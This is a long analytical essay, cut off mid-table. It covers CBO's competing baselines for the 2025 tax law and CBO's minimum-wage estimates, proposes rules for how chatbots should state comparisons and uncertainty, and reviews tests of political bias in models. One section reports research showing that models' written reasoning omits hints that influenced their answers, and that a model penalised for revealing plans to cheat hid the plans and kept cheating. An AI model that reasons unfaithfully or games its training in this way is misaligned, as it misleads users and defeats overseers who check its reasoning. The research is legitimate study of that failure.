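When a baseline is doubtful, CBO has usually kept it and published additional figures alongside it. The 2021 infrastructure law, for example, provided large one-off sums, and the rule for annual funding required CBO to project them as if Congress would repeat them every year. CBO consulted the Budget Committees, followed the statute, and told readers that the assumption had added $839 billion to projected spending from 2022 to 2032. It also typically prepares a version of its projections without such repeated emergency money.

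When a bill renews a programme that the baseline already continues, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) typically gives two figures in its cost estimate, the cost against literal current law and the extra cost against the baseline. It did this for the 2018 farm bill, which covered SNAP. CBO also counts estimates under other policy assumptions as part of its regular transparency work, and in 2025 these included the effects of extending expiring tax provisions.

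In these cases, CBO followed the statute in deciding which projection was official, and the alternative served as additional information. For the 2025 tax bill, however, a committee chairman made the alternative official.

### How $3.5 trillion became minus $0.3 trillion

Lindsey Graham, the Republican who then chaired the Senate Budget Committee, announced in spring 2025 that section 312 of the Congressional Budget Act let him determine the baseline numbers. "I have determined that current policy will be the budget baseline regarding taxation," he said, according to The Hill's *Senate budget blueprint empowers GOP chair to decide if Trump tax cuts*. The same budget resolution allowed the Finance Committee to add $1.5 trillion to deficits. Measured against current law, extending the 2017 tax cuts would have added more than twice that amount, and it would also have raised deficits after 2034,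 which the Byrd rule forbids. Merkley asked CBO about these two limits.

| CBO's findings on the finance title | January 2025 baseline | Chairman's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on deficits, 2025–2034 | Up by nearly $3.5 trillion | Down by $0.3 trillion |
| Would it raise deficits after 2034? | Yes | No |

To build the chairman's baseline, the Joint Committee on Taxation estimated the cost of extending 26 provisions of the 2017 law, and CBO added that cost to its January projections. The two scores are then:

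score on the January baseline = deficits with the bill − deficits under current law

score on the chairman's baseline = deficits with the bill − (deficits under current law + cost of the 26 extensions)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves only the cost of the extensions. The summary table that CBO (2025) published on 28 June has the exact figures for the chairman's baseline, and CRFB's *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt* converts them to current law.

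| Change in deficits, 2025–2034 | Finance title | Whole bill |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 baseline | +$3,466 billion | +$3,253 billion |
| Chairman's baseline | −$295 billion | −$508 billion |
| Difference | $3,761 billion | $3,761 billion |

The differences match because CRFB converted the figures by adding back the cost of the extensions. CBO's answer to Merkley, nearly $3.5 trillion, confirms the result for the finance title.

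Even against the chairman's baseline, which assumes that the 2017 provisions continue, the finance title lowers revenue by another $864 billion. It also lowers spending by $1,159 billion, which produces the $295 billion deficit reduction. Senate Republicans could therefore say that they had paid for their new tax cuts, as long as extending the 2017 cuts was counted as having no cost.

The minus sign confused some readers. The Bloomberg story *Senate tax bill would add $3.3 trillion to U.S. deficits, CBO says* (Dillard, 2025) shows the $507.6 billion as a cost. In CBO's table it is a decrease in the deficit, as CRFB's *The Senate OBBBA in Charts* correctly reports. A baseline that experienced budget reporters can misread will confuse most people who see it in a chatbot's answer.

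The Senate changed the bill before passing it, and the law that Trump signed on 4 July costs somewhat more. In its final table, CBO (2025) estimates that the law increases deficits by $3,394 billion against the January baseline. Leaving aside Social Security and the Postal Service, House Budget Committee Democrats (2025) report that the law increases deficits by $3,383 billion against current law and reduces them by $380 billion against the chairman's baseline. The difference is $3,763 billion, almost the same as before, because the two baselines had not changed.

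### What CBO did with two baselines

CBO published both estimates of the Senate bill, a day apart, and named the baseline in the title of each. It explained in the notes and the letter to Merkley that the chairman had adjusted one baseline and that the 1974 and 1985 budget laws governed the other. It did not say which baseline the Senate should use.

This was a good way for an office that makes no recommendations to handle the dispute, because a reader who wonders how one bill can have two scores $3.8 trillion apart can trace the difference to a particular decision by a named official. The labels could have been clearer. CBO called the chairman's version the "budget enforcement baseline for consideration in the Senate", and few people outside Congress would guess that it treats an extension of the tax cuts as free. CBO could have described it as "assuming the 2017 tax cuts continue anyway".

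The labels made no difference to the vote. The Hill reported that the presiding officer had to rely on the Budget Committee's determinations. The officer therefore used Graham's baseline and ruled that the bill did not break the Byrd rule's limit on later deficits. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, appealed, but the Senate upheld the ruling by 53 votes to 47 on 30 June, according to the Senate Periodical Press Gallery's *Monday, June 30th, 2025* (2025).

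One chairman changed the starting point for trillions of dollars of tax policy, and a simple majority was enough to protect the decision. A change to the scorekeeping guidelines requires all four scorekeepers to agree.

### The arguments over Graham's baseline

Mike Crapo, the Republican chairman of the Finance Committee, argued that extending the tax cuts "prevents a $4 trillion tax increase" and changes neither tax policy nor revenue. *Crapo Statement on JCT Analysis of Tax Title* maintains that a score should measure change from the status quo. This is a sensible description for a household, since a family that paid the lower rates in 2025 and again in 2026 would not have noticed a tax cut but would have noticed if the lower rates had expired. Graham added that earlier chairmen had used the same power to set spending levels and to instruct CBO and the Joint Committee.

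The Fiscal Times (2025) reported that Merkley called the result "magic math". Democrats on the House Budget Committee argued that nobody had ever officially directed the scorekeepers to measure tax cuts this way. When Congress extended George W. Bush's tax cuts, the official estimate used current law and came to $4 trillion. The Democrats' claim doesn't contradict Graham's precedents, which concerned spending levels rather than tax cuts.

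Some of the criticism came from the right. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, wrote that the chosen baseline "effectively hides" the $3.8 trillion cost of the extension. David Schweikert, a Republican from Arizona, proposed in *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1* (2025) that the House score the tax title against the section 257 baseline. Budget experts of various political leanings also signed a letter warning that enforcement is pointless if "Congress gets to pick the score it wants".

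CRFB's *Senate Proposes $4.2 Trillion of Tax Cuts* identifies an inconsistency that weakens the Republican case more than the lack of precedent does. Graham's baseline assumed that existing temporary tax cuts would continue, but the score assumed that the bill's new temporary tax cuts would end on schedule. If tax cuts in force normally continue, the new ones should as well. CBO later estimated that making ten of the law's temporary provisions permanent would add $858 billion to deficits, as the American Action Forum reported. Adding that amount to the enacted law's deficit reduction of about $0.4 trillion gives an increase of roughly $0.5 trillion. Part of the $858 billion is probably interest, but not enough to turn the increase back into a reduction. So the law also raises deficits under the Republicans' own principle when it is applied to both old and new tax cuts.

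Democrats also chose a convenient comparison that month. Three senior members asked CBO how many people would lose health insurance, and CBO answered 16 million by 2034. ACA Signups, a health policy website, quotes CBO's explanation that 5.1 million of these came from the scheduled expiry of larger insurance subsidies, together with half the effect of a proposed regulation. CBO had measured that part against "a policy you specified", in which the subsidies continued permanently. Democrats therefore wanted expiring health subsidies measured against the kind of baseline that they called a gimmick when Republicans applied it to expiring tax cuts. Their choice had smaller consequences than Graham's, which shaped a vote rather than a letter, but a neutrality rule has to cover both.

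CBO has since kept to current law. Its *Legislation Enacted in the First Session of the 119th Congress* (2026) puts the combined deficit increase from the 2025 session's laws at $3.5 trillion. The extended tax cuts are now current law, so new baselines include them. The argument will probably return when the temporary provisions of the law that extended them are about to expire.

Current law is the better default because it existed before the bill, so nobody could have picked it to improve that bill's score. However, it is often a poor description of how people experience a policy.

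### Baselines hidden in ordinary questions

People who use chatbots seldom mention a baseline, but many of their political questions depend on one, such as "Was the programme cut?" Suppose a programme spent $100 billion last year. Prices are rising by 3% and more people are becoming eligible, so officials project that the same service will cost $106 billion this year. Congress provides $102 billion.

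| Compared with | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's spending | $100 billion | Up by $2 billion |
| Last year's spending, adjusted for inflation | $103 billion | Down by $1 billion |
| Projected cost of the same service | $106 billion | Down by $4 billion |

The programme's defenders will say that Congress cut it by $4 billion, and the bill's sponsors will say that spending rose. Both are correct, because they use different points of comparison. A model that gives a plain yes or no when asked whether Congress cut the programme adopts one side's comparison, and its answer may not show this.

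Social Security is a larger case. CBO projects that the programme's main trust fund will run out in 2033, after which it could pay only what it collects, about a quarter less than the benefits promised in law. For a retiree promised $2,000 a month, a reform that guaranteed $1,800 would be a $200 cut from the promised benefit but a $300 increase over the roughly $1,500 the programme could afford without reform. Section 257 requires CBO to use the promised amount in its baseline. After Randy Feenstra, a Republican congressman, asked for a chart of the affordable amount in the main budget report, CBO agreed to include one starting in February 2026.

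The choice of comparison also affects the answer outside budgets. Whether crime has risen under a mayor depends on whether we compare it with the month the mayor took office, the year before, or the trend in similar cities. A minimum wage that hasn't been adjusted for ten years is the same in dollars but buys less.

### A rule for naming the comparison

A developer could write the following rule:

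> When an answer depends on a comparison, name the comparison. Use the one the user specifies. If the user specifies none, measure a bill against the official scorekeeper's standing baseline, and a change in spending against the previous year's amount, adjusted for inflation. If a second comparison in public use would reverse the direction of the answer, add it. If the main parties openly dispute which comparison is right, give the one each side uses. Say who chose each baseline, and whether they chose it for this case. Give no more than two comparisons unless the user asks for more. Do not use a second comparison to cast doubt on an established fact.

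For the invented programme, the model could follow this rule in one sentence by saying that spending rose by $2 billion, but by less than inflation, so the money buys about 1% less than last year. If the parties were arguing about the projected cost, the model would give both the $2 billion rise and the $4 billion shortfall, and say which side uses each figure.

If asked whether the 2025 tax law adds to the deficit, the model would answer that it does, by about $3.4 trillion over ten years, measured against CBO's standing baseline. It would then explain that the law lowers deficits by about $0.4 trillion if one assumes that the 2017 tax cuts would have continued anyway, as the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee did for the bill. If asked about the figure of 16 million people without insurance, it would have to say that 5.1 million of that total comes from a comparison that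 Democrats requested. An evaluator could pair these two questions, since the rule requires an answer that is awkward for Republicans in the first and for Democrats in the second.

Most of the rule is easy to check from a single answer. A grader can tell whether the answer names a comparison and its author, and can use simple arithmetic to see whether a different comparison would reverse the result. Deciding whether the parties "openly dispute" a baseline takes some research, but statements like Crapo's and Merkley's are public, and a grader can ask for one such statement from each side.

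Businesses that build products on a model also have a duty to say who chose the point of comparison. If a campaign group sets its chatbot to measure every tax bill against current policy, users should at least see the words "compared with continuing today's tax rates, the measure this service uses".

The limit of two comparisons keeps thorough models from giving too many. The 2025 law can be scored with or without interest, with or without effects on the economy, with its temporary provisions ending or continuing, and against either of two baselines, which makes 16 possible totals. A reader would learn very little from a list of all 16, and a slanted model could put the most important one in the middle, where it is easy to miss. Two figures and an offer of more will serve nearly all readers better.

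Parties may also invent baselines to win arguments. If the model includes every disputed comparison, a party can get half of each answer by making one up. Requiring that the comparison be in public use stops the crudest attempts, but it would not have stopped Graham, whose baseline governed a Senate vote. Leaving his baseline out would have hidden the reason the bill could pass. The model should include such a baseline, but put the established one first and say that someone chose the new one for the occasion. If there is room, it should also mention any inconsistency that reverses the result, such as treating old and new temporary tax cuts differently.

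A user can do the same thing on a smaller scale by asking how much a law saves "compared with continuing current policy." The AI system should give that figure. However the question is worded, the rule still requires the second comparison if it reverses the answer.

The last sentence of the rule deals with false balance. The temperature record over many decades shows a clear rise, but people who doubted global warming used to start their charts in 1998, an exceptionally hot year, so that the next decade would show little warming. That comparison was in public use and appeared to reverse the answer, but it was no reason to describe warming as a matter of perspective. If a user brings up 1998, the model should explain why the starting year misleads.

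It is also settled that the government will borrow more under the tax law than it would have if the 2017 tax cuts had expired. Both of CBO's estimates imply this, since the projected deficits with the bill are the same in each. A model would be wrong to report that experts disagree about whether extending the tax cuts requires borrowing. The parties disagree about whether to count that borrowing as an effect of the bill.

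## Stating assumptions and uncertainty

Legislators who agree on the baseline can still dispute a score, because every estimate also depends on how people will react to the bill. Nobody knows how many states will apply for a grant, or how many employers will hire fewer people when wages rise, so CBO's analysts have to make assumptions. The agency publishes many of them, partly so that readers can judge how an estimate might change if circumstances turned out differently.

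### What CBO publishes and what it keeps private

CBO describes the basis of both its reports and its cost estimates. Its analysts draw on published research, government and private data, their own knowledge of federal programmes, and conversations with outside experts, including professors, think-tank staff and industry representatives. CBO also explains how similar its cost estimates are to earlier ones.

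CBO aims for the middle of the likely outcomes, which helps readers interpret a single number. An agency that preferred to be safe might publish a pessimistic figure, and legislators would have to guess how much caution it had added.

CBO posts data, computer code and documentation for its models "when practicable". Outsiders can download the code for CapTax, its model of how federal taxes affect the incentive to invest. But CBO provides only an overview of its life-cycle growth model, which estimates the long-term effects of tax and spending changes.

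CBO keeps its preliminary estimates for private drafts confidential, along with the name of the committee that asked, so the public may never learn which versions of a bill a committee dropped after seeing the estimates. Time also limits what CBO discloses. In 2021 it said that Congress sometimes moves too fast for extensive explanations, and that staff who explain finished estimates have less time for new ones.

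Publishing all of CBO's code would not fully explain its estimates, because they also depend on analysts' judgment. "Models do not produce CBO's estimates; CBO does," CBO told readers of its website in 2024. A model often misses some of a bill's effects, so analysts combine its results with other evidence until the estimate matches what they think the best research suggests. Outsiders can't reproduce that judgment by rerunning the model. CBO can at most write down what the analyst considered, and its work on the minimum wage shows how thorough that record can be.

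### The assumption behind the 2019 minimum-wage report

The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. In July 2019, shortly before the House was due to vote on a Democratic bill to raise it to $15, the agency published CBO's *The Effects on Employment and Family Income* (2019). It estimated what a $15 minimum would do in 2025:

- 17 million workers who would otherwise earn less than $15 would get higher pay, and another 10 million who earned slightly more might get a raise too.
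- 1.3 million workers would be without a job in an average week. This was the median estimate, which CBO considered equally likely to be too high or too low.
- The change in employment had a two-thirds chance of falling between about zero and a loss of 3.7 million.
- The number of people in poverty would fall by 1.3 million, which matches the job loss only by coincidence.

Workers who kept their jobs would gain $64 billion in that year, and those without jobs would lose $20 billion. Business owners would lose $14 billion, and consumers would lose $39 billion through higher prices. Total family income would therefore fall by about $9 billion, or 0.1%, although families below the poverty line would gain about $8 billion.

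The job loss depends heavily on how strongly employers respond to higher wages. Economists express this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in wages. In simplified form, the calculation is:

change in jobs = affected workers × percentage rise in their wages × elasticity

Suppose a law raises the pay of a million workers by 20%. If the elasticity of employment with respect to wages is −0.25, employment among them falls by 5%, or 50,000 jobs. If the elasticity is zero, no jobs are lost, and if it is −0.75, 150,000 are lost.

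CBO chose −0.25 as its median employment elasticity for the first year after a typical past minimum-wage increase. It relied most on 11 studies. Three found that employment rose, three found small losses, with elasticities of −0.1 or −0.2, and five found large losses, with elasticities from −0.9 to −1.7. No study fell between −0.2 and −0.9. The middle study of the 11 was at −0.2, and CBO warned that removing it would move the median to −0.55, more than twice the figure it used.

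The analysts explained why they stayed near the smaller number. Journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect, so the published results may exaggerate job losses. Several studies covered unusually large increases. Other research suggested that adults' jobs are no more sensitive than teenagers', which have been studied much more. CBO considered averaging the studies, weighted by statistical precision, but decided against it because it thought most of the uncertainty came from the studies' designs. For the $15 proposal, it used a stronger response than −0.25, mainly because employers would have years to adjust.

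The Congressional Budget Office later published the code for these elasticities and compared its figure with two outside reviews. The economists David Neumark and Peter Shirley had found a median that was about the same as CBO's figure after the agency converted it to the same scale. Arindrajit Dube, in a study for the British government, had found −0.17, about two-thirds the size of CBO's figure. Readers can use the code to repeat the arithmetic, but not to determine how much the analysts should have adjusted for publication bias.

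Disclosure gave critics something specific to attack. The study with the most positive result found an elasticity of 0.4, and one of its authors responded to CBO in *Low-wage workers will see huge gains from minimum wage hike, CBO finds*, published by the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a left-leaning think tank. The response argued that the study had covered 138 increases and all low-wage workers, whereas others that influenced CBO covered only a few increases or particular groups, such as restaurant staff. Its author has an obvious interest in the matter, but other economists can check the argument. But two years later, EPI said it could not work out how much the assumption about jobs affected CBO's budget estimate for a new $15 bill, because CBO had not published the necessary information.

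### How the estimate changed

CBO published estimates for two later Democratic bills. The first estimate appeared in February 2021. The second, *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023), reduced the assumed response because several new studies had found smaller job losses.

| | 2019 report | 2021 report | 2023 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed minimum wage | $15 by 2025 | $15 by 2025 | $17 by 2029 |
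| Elasticity for a typical past increase | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| Main estimate of jobs lost | 1.3 million (median) | 1.4 million (mean) | 0.7 million (mean) |
| Fall in the number of people in poverty | 1.3 million | 0.9 million | 0.4 million |

In the first two columns, the 2019 figure is a median and the 2021 figure is a mean, the average of all the outcomes the analysts simulated. The mean tends to be larger because a modest chance of very large losses pulls it up, so the difference between the columns doesn't necessarily mean that CBO had become slightly more pessimistic about jobs. In 2023 CBO gave both, a mean of 0.7 million and a median of 0.5 million. "The middle of the range" can refer to either, so analysts should say which they mean.

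The new elasticity explains only part of the lower figure for 2023. Wages had grown faster than CBO expected, so it estimated that the $17 minimum would directly affect 8.9 million workers, about half as many as the $15 minimum in the 2019 report. CBO warned that its 2021 and 2023 results are not directly comparable, because the bills, the method and the economy all differed. An analyst has to change one assumption and hold everything else constant to learn its effect.

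### One document, two sets of numbers

On the day the 2019 report came out, each party cited figures that suited it. In *Chairman Scott Statement on CBO Report on Minimum Wage* (2019), Bobby Scott, the Democratic chairman of the House Committee on Education and Labor, said the bill would give "up to 27 million workers a raise" and lift 1.3 million people out of poverty. ThinkProgress, a left-wing news site, quoted the Republicans Steve Womack and Kevin McCarthy, both warning of "up to 3.7 million" lost jobs. Steve Scalise, another Republican leader, compared this to "the entire state of Oklahoma losing their job", according to Fox Business' *Republicans slam Democrats' $15 minimum wage bill*.

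All these figures come from the same report, and the words "up to" made each defensible. Scott reached 27 million by adding the 10 million workers who might get a raise to the 17 million whose pay CBO expected to rise. The Republicans used the worse end of the likely range, which was nearly three times the median. Scott also said the bill would boost economic growth, but CBO expected a small boost for a few years, then slightly lower output by 2025.

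The same thing happened in 2023. Republicans on the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee said in a headline that the bill would "Cost 1.4 Million American Jobs", which was the high end of CBO's likely range and twice its mean estimate. Democrats on the House Committee on Education and the Workforce (2023) promised raises for up to 19 million workers, again by counting everyone who might get one.

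CBO could hardly have prevented this, since it had put the median and the range together on the report's opening page. Journalists could easily report both, as Morath (2019) did in the *Wall Street Journal* article *$15 Minimum Wage Would Bring Mixed Fortunes for U.S. Workers*. A chatbot has a similar choice every time someone asks about the minimum wage, and it can slant its answer without saying anything false by choosing which figure to quote.

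### A rule for stating assumptions

A developer could write this rule:

When an AI system's answer rests on an estimate, it should give the central figure and the likely range together, never one end of the range alone, and say how likely the true figure is to fall inside the range. It should also name the one or two assumptions that would change the answer most, and say how changing each one in either direction would affect the answer. If no plausible assumption would change the answer, the system should not suggest that one would.

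Suppose a user asks whether a $17 minimum wage would reduce employment. The model could reply that it probably would, and that CBO's median estimate in 2023 was 500,000 fewer jobs in 2029, with a two-thirds chance of a loss between zero and 1.4 million. It would add that CBO also expected 400,000 fewer people in poverty, and that these results depend mainly on how strongly employers respond. The loss could exceed a million jobs if employers react strongly, but if they barely react, few jobs would disappear and more people would escape poverty. Faster wage growth without the law would make all these effects smaller.

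The same rule applies to policies that the other party favours. For a tax cut, the model might name the assumption about how much extra investment it would cause, which Republicans tend to put higher than Democrats do. The rule requires the model to say that an assumption could be too high or too low, because a slanted model could otherwise question only the assumptions that favour one side. For example, it might mention that employers could respond more strongly than CBO expects but not that they could respond less.

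A grader can tell from one answer whether it includes a range and an assumption, but judging whether the model picked the assumption that matters most is harder. For the minimum wage, CBO names the two main sources of uncertainty, so the grader can compare the answer with those. On a question such as whether longer prison sentences reduce crime, there may be no official source that does this, and the grader would need to know the research.

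The limit of one or two assumptions keeps a model from burying its answer under qualifications. The last sentence of the rule also keeps it from claiming uncertainty where there is none. For example, CBO is unsure how many people a higher minimum wage would lift out of poverty, but all its analyses since 2014 have found a net reduction in poverty. A model that called even the direction of CBO's finding unclear would break this part of the rule.

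### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

A model could follow this rule and still mislead people, because the assumption it names may not have affected its answer. This is the main difference between a model's explanation and CBO's.

A CBO analyst may have private motives too, and may have preferred an elasticity of −0.25 before finding reasons for it. But the job estimate follows from the published method regardless of those motives, and another economist can recalculate it with a different elasticity. A language model generates both its answer and its explanation as text, and the explanation can be correct about the economics without describing how the model arrived at the answer. Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reports what led to the answer.

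Many chatbots now write out their reasoning at length before they reply. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether this written reasoning discloses what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably influenced it, so faithful reasoning would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

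A close political equivalent of the professor's remark is a user mentioning that they vote Republican before asking about the minimum wage. If the model shifts its estimate to please the user, its reasoning may still discuss only employment studies, and a reader would see nothing wrong with it.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports unfaithful reasoning that appeared without any planted hints. The researchers asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then asked again with the two reversed. Some models answered yes both times and wrote a coherent argument for each answer. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself this way on 13% of the question pairs, but the best reasoning models did so on well under 1%. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the rates are out of date. The wide gap between models is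 still a reason to test each new one instead of assuming that its reasoning is or isn't faithful.

Training can also make the problem worse. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide the plan and kept cheating, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked.

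These experiments concerned cheating and exam questions, but developers who want politically neutral models could easily make the same mistake. If a company penalises any reasoning that mentions a politician's party, the model might learn to ignore the party, or it might learn to stop mentioning the party while still letting it affect the answer. The reasoning would look equally neutral in both cases.

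### Changing the assumption to see whether the answer moves

Outsiders can test whether a model's stated reason affects its answer by changing the assumption the model named, asking again, and seeing whether the answer moves in the right direction by about the right amount. They need this test because they can't tell the model's real reasons from its explanation.

For the minimum wage, the simplified formula shows roughly what to expect. If the model gives CBO's median of 500,000 lost jobs and says that the figure depends on employers' response, a tester could add one of these instructions to the original question:

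| Added instruction | Answer to expect |
|---|---|
| Assume employers respond half as strongly | About 250,000 jobs lost |
| Assume employers respond twice as strongly | About 1 million jobs lost |
| Assume the bill has a different number | No change |

The tester should run each version in a new conversation, because a model with its earlier answer in context may make the new one consistent with it. The tester should also run every version several times, including the original, because a model's answers to the same question vary.

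Changing the bill's number serves as a control, because a model may change its answer just because the added instruction suggests that it should. If the answer also changes when only the bill's number does, the model is reacting to the prompt rather than the economics. If the answer stays at 500,000 whatever the tester assumes about employers, it didn't depend on the stated assumption.

Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass shows that the stated reason had some influence, but not that it was the only one. A model could respond correctly to every change in the elasticity and still shade its answers to suit the user's party, just as the models in Anthropic's experiment could discuss a question sensibly while following a hint. Testers therefore also have to vary details the model did not mention, such as the user's politics or the party that sponsored the bill.

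The test is also easier to run on questions with numerical answers. If a model lists the number of people who lack identification as an assumption behind its view of a voting law, a tester can double that number and check whether the view moves in the right direction, but nobody can say exactly how far it should move.

Even so, any user can try the check with two or three questions, without access to the model's inner workings. CBO is harder to question this way. CBO's *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, an online tool last updated in January 2024, lets users vary the wage, the date, the treatment of tipped workers and the adjustment for inflation. They can't vary employers' response, the assumption economists argue about most. A skilled reader could change it in the code posted with the tool, but that code uses the method from before the 2023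 revision.

A developer that adopts the rule should run the check on a sample of answers and publish the results. It should count an answer as a failure if changing the stated assumption doesn't change the answer, even if the original figure was accurate, because the explanation leads readers to argue about an assumption that had no effect.

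## Testing whether a model is even-handed

Changing an assumption and asking again can show whether a model's stated reason affects its estimate. But a model could pass that check and still write better speeches for one party or favor one side when answering open questions. Researchers test for these faults separately, and a model can do well on one test and badly on another.

### Opposite requests compared

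Anthropic uses paired prompts to test whether a model treats both political sides alike, as a good budget scorekeeper treats their proposals. A pair might be a request for an essay defending Democratic health policy and a request for one defending Republican health policy. The model answers each in a separate conversation, and a grader compares the answers.

The November 2025 version had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, across nine types of task, including persuasive essays, reviews of evidence and funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on even-handedness, acknowledgment of opposing perspectives, and refusals. To grade even-handedness, it compared the depth of the two answers, how well they engaged with the request, and the strength of their evidence. A model would fail if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one position and only bullet points for the other.

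Anthropic considers four models roughly equal in even-handedness: Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%), Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%). GPT-5 scored 89%. Llama 4 scored 66%, so it treated about one pair of prompts in three unequally. It also refused most often, in 9% of cases.

Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. This difference may partly explain GPT-5's lower score, although Gemini scored highest and also had no system prompt.

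The figures for opposing perspectives are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its answers, more than any other model, and Anthropic treats a higher figure as a sign that a model considers counterarguments. But some prompts asked for persuasive essays, where an unrequested rebuttal is a fault under the convention for directed requests proposed earlier.

Paired prompts also lack an outside standard, so two equally weak answers can pass. When the evidence for one position is stronger, a model may have to hide that to get full marks, because the grader looks for evidence of similar strength on both sides. CBO applies the same method to every bill, but its estimates don't have to be equally favorable to each sponsor.

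Developers have since replaced all six models. Anthropic has reported on political bias for each of its own models since February 2025, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on even-handedness. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer comparison across companies, applying a similar grading procedure to 11 models in 16 languages. The grader judged 14.5% of 12,318 pairs to be unequal. The failures were concentrated in gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60% to 75% of pairs passed, and the imbalance was in the same direction in every model. A developer that publishes only an overall score would hide this pattern, even though users are especially likely to look for bias on these subjects.

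### Questions that push the model

A CBO analyst should give a hostile chairman the same estimate as a friendly one. OpenAI tests for something similar by using five versions of each question, which range from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal version includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one includes the claim that the country is being invaded.

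The grader checks each answer for the five faults OpenAI identified and scores it from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. In October 2025 OpenAI reported worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero, so the scale is best for comparing models.

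All the models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but did worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions reduced their objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. When the models failed, they usually stated political opinions as their own, covered one side more fully, or matched the user's heated language, and refusals were rare.

OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That is a share of all responses, and most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1% of the political responses could be biased. OpenAI acknowledges that the rate is low partly because slanted political questions are rare.

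### What a model says when nobody steers it

Rivlin insisted that people had to see CBO as objective. Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured how people see language models. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed Americans the answers without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people, who compared the answers in pairs.

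Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw almost every model as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. When researchers added a simple instruction to be neutral, people saw less slant (especially Republicans) and were more satisfied with the answers.

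People can mistake an accurate answer for a slanted one. If one party's politicians deny a well-established finding, a model that reports the finding will seem to favour their opponents. This can't easily explain the whole result, though, because Democrats, who had less reason to complain, saw the slant too.

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* ran a test that relied on the content of the answers. It asked six models about controversial political matters to see whether they gave balanced responses, as Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes. It then sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

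| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gab, a right-wing social media platform, says it built Arya on conservative principles, so Arya's score suggests that a developer's intentions alone don't determine how a model answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still leaned left more often than right. Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

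The percentages are consistent with a test of about 30 questions, where each answer is worth about three percentage points. The gap between Claude and Grok is therefore meaningless, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is too large to dismiss.

The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a model shouldn't have to argue for them. That may justify some one-sided answers, but not GPT-5.5's answers in favor of higher taxes on the wealthy and against the death penalty, since people's views on both depend largely on their values. CBO would describe the effects of either policy without taking a position on it.

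A test that counts sides also has a drawback, because giving an argument for another side helps a model's score however weak the argument is. When the *Post* asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which was that conquest could strengthen the economy.

### Answers that both sides approve of

CBO needs both parties to accept its work, and a model could have no measurable slant yet still fail to win that acceptance. For example, a model that refuses to answer a question favours no side but may still annoy everyone. Maximum equal approval, which Jonathan Stray proposed for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, measures acceptance directly. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned the proposal into a formula and tested it on a large scale.

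Let x be a question and y a possible answer. Let s₁(x, y) be the average approval of that answer among people on one side of the issue, and s₂(x, y) the average on the other side. The researchers keep only the answers on the Pareto frontier, P(x). An answer is on the frontier if no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The neutral answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides:

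y* = the answer y in P(x) that minimises |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

In the study, people rated how far they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the ratings to numbers, from 0 for "strongly disagree" and 0.25 for "disagree" up to 1 for "strongly agree". A score of 0.68 therefore means that the average rating was slightly below "agree" (0.75), not that 68% of people approved.

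As a worked example, we can treat the study's averages as scores for eight answers to a single question. Five are default answers, which the models gave with minimal instruction. GPT wrote the other three on request, one favoring each side and one balanced.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | Yes | 0.26 |
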